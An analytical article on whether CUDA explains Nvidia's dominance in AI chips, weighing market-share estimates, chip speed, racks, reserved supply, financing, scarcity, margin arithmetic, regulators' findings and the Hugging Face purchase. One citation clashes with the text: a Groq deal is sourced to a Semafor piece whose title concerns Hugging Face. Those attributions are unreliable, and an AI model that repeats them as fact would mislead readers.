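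| Estimate | What it counts | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Analysts, at the peak | Revenue from accelerators | 87% |
| Silicon Analysts, mid-2026 | Revenue from accelerators | About 75% |
| JPMorgan, 2023 to 2025 | Revenue from AI chips | 83% |
| JPMorgan, November 2026 | Computing that leading laboratories have contracted to buy | 39% |
| The same, without OpenAI's orders from AMD and Broadcom | Computing that leading laboratories have contracted to buy | About 64% |

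The two estimates from Silicon Analysts are the best guide to the trend because they use the same measure at different times. They show that Nvidia's share has fallen 12 points from its peak. 研外之意 sees this as a sign that Nvidia is becoming replaceable, but a company can lose share while its business grows rapidly.

Suppose customers spend $100 on accelerators, $87 of it with Nvidia. If Nvidia's sales then double to $174 and its share falls to 75%, the market must have grown to $232. Rivals' sales have more than quadrupled, from $13 to $58, but Nvidia has still added $87 in sales and its rivals only $45. A customer can contribute to both trends by doubling its orders from Nvidia and starting to buy TPUs.

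Revenue also overstates Nvidia's share of computing if its rivals charge less. If they charged 40% less for the same amount of computing, 75% of the revenue would correspond to about 64% of the computing. Counting the chips that Google makes for its own use would lower Nvidia's share further.

None of these estimates separates training from inference, and neither does Nvidia's reporting. CUDA's critics expect it to lose inference first. But in June, *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) described Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training deeper into inference. A falling share of total revenue is compatible with either view.

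### What CUDA alone can't explain

If CUDA alone explained Nvidia's dominance, customers would be satisfied with any Nvidia chip that ran their code and would refuse rival chips even when they couldn't buy enough of Nvidia's. Each of the other explanations leads to at least one prediction that doesn't follow from CUDA alone.

| Explanation | What it predicts that CUDA alone doesn't |
|---|---|
| Faster chips | Customers abandon older Nvidia chips although these run the same software |
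| Links and whole racks | Customers pay for Nvidia's links even with chips that can't run CUDA |
| Reserved supply | Rivals lose sales because they can't make enough chips |
| Financing | Sales depend on Nvidia's guarantees and fall when it withdraws them |
| Scarcity of all AI chips | Rivals sell out too, and Nvidia's margin falls once supply catches up |

There is good evidence that customers also value faster chips. By the autumn of 2025, Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips had fallen to about $2 billion a quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. Customers were buying Blackwell instead, even though nearly all CUDA code ran on Hopper. A year later, Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov. Customers switched partly because of what Nvidia chose to make, but they wouldn't have bought new systems on this scale if they wanted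 only compatibility.

Nvidia also agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion for assets from Groq, which makes fast inference chips outside the CUDA platform, according to Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*. Nvidia would have had little reason to spend so much on another company's hardware if CUDA were enough to keep inference customers who want quick answers.

TechPowerUp reports that Nvidia has deepened its work with the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek on NVLink Fusion, which uses Nvidia's links to connect other companies' chips in its racks. Those chips don't run CUDA kernels, so CUDA can't be the reason their makers want the links. Nvidia doesn't publish its revenue from NVLink Fusion, which could still be very small.

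The advantage of whole racks is clearer in speed tests, where the GB200 rack was well ahead of the B200 on GLM-5.3 although both run CUDA. Blackwood explains that cloud companies care about this because they now buy complete systems, so networking, memory, power, cooling and the ease of installing software all affect how much work they get from each GPU.

Racks can also reduce the time expensive machines stand idle, so their owners can start earning from them sooner. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, writes that hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. Nvidia's software accounts for some of the time saved, but much of it must come from the design of the machines and from practice with the previous generation.

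Nvidia has reserved supply through $390 billion of purchase commitments, according to Tunguz. The products it sold last quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than three years of costs at that rate, or a little under two years if sales grow as Nvidia forecasts. Kerravala reports that some of Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

Nvidia's rivals need many of the same things it does, including advanced memory and the packaging that joins memory to the processor. 研外之意 argues that Nvidia's hold on over 60% of TSMC's packaging capacity protects it more than CUDA does. Even a rival with better software or a more efficient design can't ship chips that TSMC lacks the capacity to package.

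Packaging capacity probably explains only part of Nvidia's dominance. If Nvidia uses 60% of the capacity and earns 75% of the revenue, it earns about twice as much per unit of packaging as other companies do. Customers must be paying for something besides the packaged silicon, such as speed, software or the rest of the rack. The comparison is rough because revenue figures miss many of the chips that Google and Amazon use themselves.

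Supply and CUDA also reinforce each other. A company can promise its suppliers $390 billion only if it is confident of selling the products, and loyal software users help give it that confidence. AMD would take a much greater risk if it promised as much.

**Financing.** Sales to customers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled in a year, as one would expect if Nvidia's guarantees helped them buy. Nvidia has also agreed to lease $102 billion of cloud and data centre capacity, according to Tunguz, including $32 billion directly from neoclouds. In such a deal, Nvidia sells chips to a company and then rents capacity from it.

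But CUDA could produce the same pattern, since smaller buyers have the most trouble leaving it. A better test may come soon. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, said in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined & selective" in its support for neoclouds. If neoclouds order less as the guarantees become scarcer, although their customers' software hasn't changed, financing must have been important.

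Scarcity is the explanation that fits the market share figures best. When there aren't enough AI chips, customers buy whatever Nvidia can deliver and then turn to its rivals, so everyone's sales grow and Nvidia's share falls. VectorShift's November 2025 summary describes clouds as sold out, with even Ampere GPUs, introduced in 2020, in full use. Power, financing, memory and chip factories all limited supply. Some of the recent interest in Amazon's Trainium came from customers who couldn't get Nvidia's chips.

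When AI chips are scarce, it can be hard to tell how much CUDA contributes to Nvidia's dominance. Some customers buy from rivals they would otherwise avoid because of the software, which makes CUDA look less important than it is. But the shortage also lets Nvidia keep its prices high without any help from CUDA, and those prices can be mistaken for evidence of CUDA's strength.

The best evidence that CUDA itself contributes to Nvidia's dominance is still Amazon's internal documents, in which employees partly blamed CUDA for customers' reluctance to use Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. But Nvidia's chips were also much faster at the time.

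Kerravala argues that Nvidia's moat "was never the silicon" but the layers of systems, software and supply chain built around it. He treats the week after Huang's resignation as the first real test of this and thinks the moat is holding. But a week is too short for customers to change suppliers, and the strong forecast depends largely on orders they had already planned. The speed tests are also evidence that the silicon matters. His account is more convincing as a warning against crediting any one layer, including CUDA.

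### What does a 74.8% margin measure?

For every $100 of Nvidia's sales, the products cost it $25.20. A company with the same costs and a gross margin of *m* would charge

$25.20 / (1 − *m*)

AMD's gross margin was 54% in the last quarter of 2025. On the adjusted measure that AMD emphasises, it was 57%, helped by sales of chips whose value AMD had already written off. Nvidia's gross margin in fiscal 2021, before the current AI boom, was about 62%.

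| Gross margin | Price for products that cost $25.20 | How much more Nvidia charges |
|---|---|---|
| 54% (AMD, late 2025) | $54.80 | $45.20 |
| 57% (AMD, adjusted) | $58.60 | $41.40 |
| 62% (Nvidia, fiscal 2021) | $66.30 | $33.70 |

The $41.40 measures all of Nvidia's extra pricing power compared with AMD, whatever the source, so it would be a mistake to call it "the CUDA premium". If Nvidia makes a faster product from the same $25.20 of materials and manufacturing, customers will pay more for it even if every program runs equally well on both companies' chips. They will also pay more if only Nvidia can deliver this year.

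AMD isn't a neutral baseline either. Its margin covers processors for PCs, servers and games consoles as well as AI chips. AMD also benefits from the shortage and Nvidia's high prices, so some of its margin comes from pricing power too.

CUDA was already about 14 years old in fiscal 2021, so if it alone could support a margin of 75%, Nvidia should have been earning something closer to that by then. Its margin rose when demand for AI chips soared. But nearly half of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2021 were gaming products, which don't depend much on CUDA, so some of the increase reflects a change in what Nvidia sells.

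The cost of developing CUDA doesn't explain Nvidia's margin. The company's operating expenses, which include research, software, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, or about $7.90 for every $100 of sales. Even if all of that had gone to CUDA, Nvidia would still have made an operating profit of about $67 per $100 of sales.

The earlier examples of switching costs give a better idea of how much CUDA contributes to Nvidia's dominance. If a laboratory spends $32 billion a year on chips and a port costs it $500 million a year, leaving CUDA costs $1.56 for every $100 it spends on chips, a tiny part of the $41.40 difference between Nvidia's price and AMD's. A $50 million port costs $5 per $100 for a company that spends $1 billion, and $50 per $100 for one that spends $100 million, which is more than the whole price difference.

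More than half of Nvidia's data centre revenue comes from hyperscalers, whose costs for porting their own work are at the low end of this range. But they also buy GPUs to rent to customers with CUDA code, so Nvidia's sales to them may depend on thousands of porting projects that the hyperscalers don't control.

Rental prices give another rough measure of switching costs. AMD's chips run GLM-5.3 for less at Vultr and Oracle, so customers there who still choose Nvidia are paying $6 to $22 of every $100 for something other than speed on that model, such as avoiding the work of porting their software. These figures cover only two clouds and one model, but they suggest that switching costs account for well under $41.40 of Nvidia's price for many renters.

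None of this counts the value of Nvidia's tuned libraries, which make its chips run faster. In the 2024 tests, AMD's MI300X was slower than Nvidia's H100 at matrix multiplication despite having a higher rated speed, so software probably accounted for much of what looked like better hardware. The software's value varies from model to model and can change within weeks, so it would be misleading to give a single percentage for how much of Nvidia's profits come from CUDA.

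Rising costs may soon provide a better test. At the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast, its costs will be $28.50 for every $100 of sales. To get back to a margin of 74.8%, it would have to charge about $113 for the same products. If it tries to raise prices that much in fiscal 2028 and all its customers accept, that would point to scarcity or better products. If hyperscalers cut their orders but smaller companies with CUDA code kept buying, switching costs would be the more likely explanation.

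### What have competition authorities found?

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, gave the most direct official warning about CUDA in a June 2024 opinion on generative AI. It was concerned that the sector depended on CUDA, which it described as the only software fully compatible with the GPUs that had become essential for this kind of computing. It was also worried about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

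The opinion reviewed a whole industry and identified risks but didn't find that Nvidia had broken the law. Reuters reported soon afterwards that the authority was preparing charges, though none followed in the next year.

The French authority's concern about compatibility applies most strongly to customers who need Nvidia's GPUs. A company that can run its PyTorch model on a TPU doesn't need software compatible with Nvidia's chips. Running PyTorch models on Google's or Amazon's chips was much harder in 2024, before the two companies had released native PyTorch backends, so the authority might describe the problem differently today.

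Other authorities have concentrated on other parts of Nvidia's business:

- The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for sharing GPUs among many jobs, in December 2024. It concluded that customers would still have alternatives that worked with Nvidia's chips.
- China's market regulator said in September 2025 that, according to its preliminary findings, Nvidia had violated the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerned conditions that China had attached to Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of network equipment.
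- In the US, news outlets reported in 2024 that the Justice Department was looking into complaints that Nvidia punished customers for buying from rivals. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit.

If the American complaints were true, they would support the supply explanation. A cloud company might avoid AMD for fear of getting fewer Nvidia GPUs, even if its customers' code ran perfectly on both companies' chips. Outsiders would see this as loyalty to CUDA. The neocloud executive who feared offending Huang described a similar worry, but an anonymous remark and complaints don't prove that Nvidia punishes anyone.

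Nvidia says in its annual reports that regulators in the European Union, Britain, China, South Korea and elsewhere have requested information about its GPU sales, how it allocates scarce supply, and its investments in AI companies. It also lists business risks, including dependence on a few large customers, competition from chips those customers design, long waits for components, and export controls that could help foreign rivals build their own developer communities. Nvidia includes these warnings partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so they don't show which risks its managers consider most likely.

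The filing for the latest quarter may add to this list. Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, reported on 17 November that Nvidia, which traditionally files on the day of its results, would file this one in "the coming weeks".

### Why does Nvidia want Hugging Face?

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive wrote that more than 18 million people share over 3 million models on the site, and that more than 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt and run AI (Huang 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Huang said he wanted to give open models a larger audience and to improve the site's reliability, safety, model testing and tools for running models. He also said that the idea came from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue.

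Hugging Face sits above both CUDA and PyTorch in the software stack. Developers often choose a model there before deciding where to run it. Nvidia's rivals depend on the site too. Google tested TorchTPU on Hugging Face's 5,000 most downloaded models, and Amazon advertises that Hugging Face's libraries work on Trainium. If PyTorch makes the layers below it easier to replace, owning the site where developers find models could help Nvidia keep those developers.

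Nvidia could gain an advantage without blocking rival chips. Its engineers could make sure every new model launches with a version tuned for Nvidia's GPUs, and the site could run models on Nvidia's chips by default. Developers could still choose a TPU, but they might have to wait for a fast version or set it up by hand. Nvidia's early support for new PyTorch operators worked in a similar way.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, cloud and kind of accelerator, and that its users wouldn't need Nvidia's chips. He didn't promise other chips equal engineering effort or equally prominent buttons. In his announcement, he also didn't mention a time limit or an outside body to enforce the promise. Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that analysts are watching whether Nvidia can keep the site open.

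Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) interprets the purchase as part of an effort to increase Nvidia's control over AI software and developers' tools. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Nvidia's best customers are becoming its biggest threat*, calls it a defence against customers who are building their own chips. The purchase can't be much of a direct defence, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly run their own closed models and don't need Hugging Face to move those to another chip.

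Nvidia's recent $6 billion agreement with Poolside, which builds open-weight models, could help Nvidia indirectly by making open models more popular. When a company uses a closed model, the provider chooses the chips and has the resources to switch away from Nvidia. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on rented machines makes that choice itself, and it is more likely to choose Nvidia's GPUs because they are familiar and nearly every model works on them.

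Open models also help Nvidia's competitors. Anyone can copy them to another site, and serving engines such as vLLM run many of them on AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs. If Nvidia favoured its own chips too openly, developers and rival chip makers would have a reason to build a replacement site, which would be much easier than replacing CUDA's libraries.

The purchase price doesn't prove that Nvidia is worried about CUDA. Morningstar's *Nvidia* describes the deal as both offensive and defensive but immaterial to the company's future results. At last quarter's rate, Nvidia earns the $12.93 billion price in profit in about 18 days, so even a small risk of losing developers at the layer above CUDA could justify the cost.
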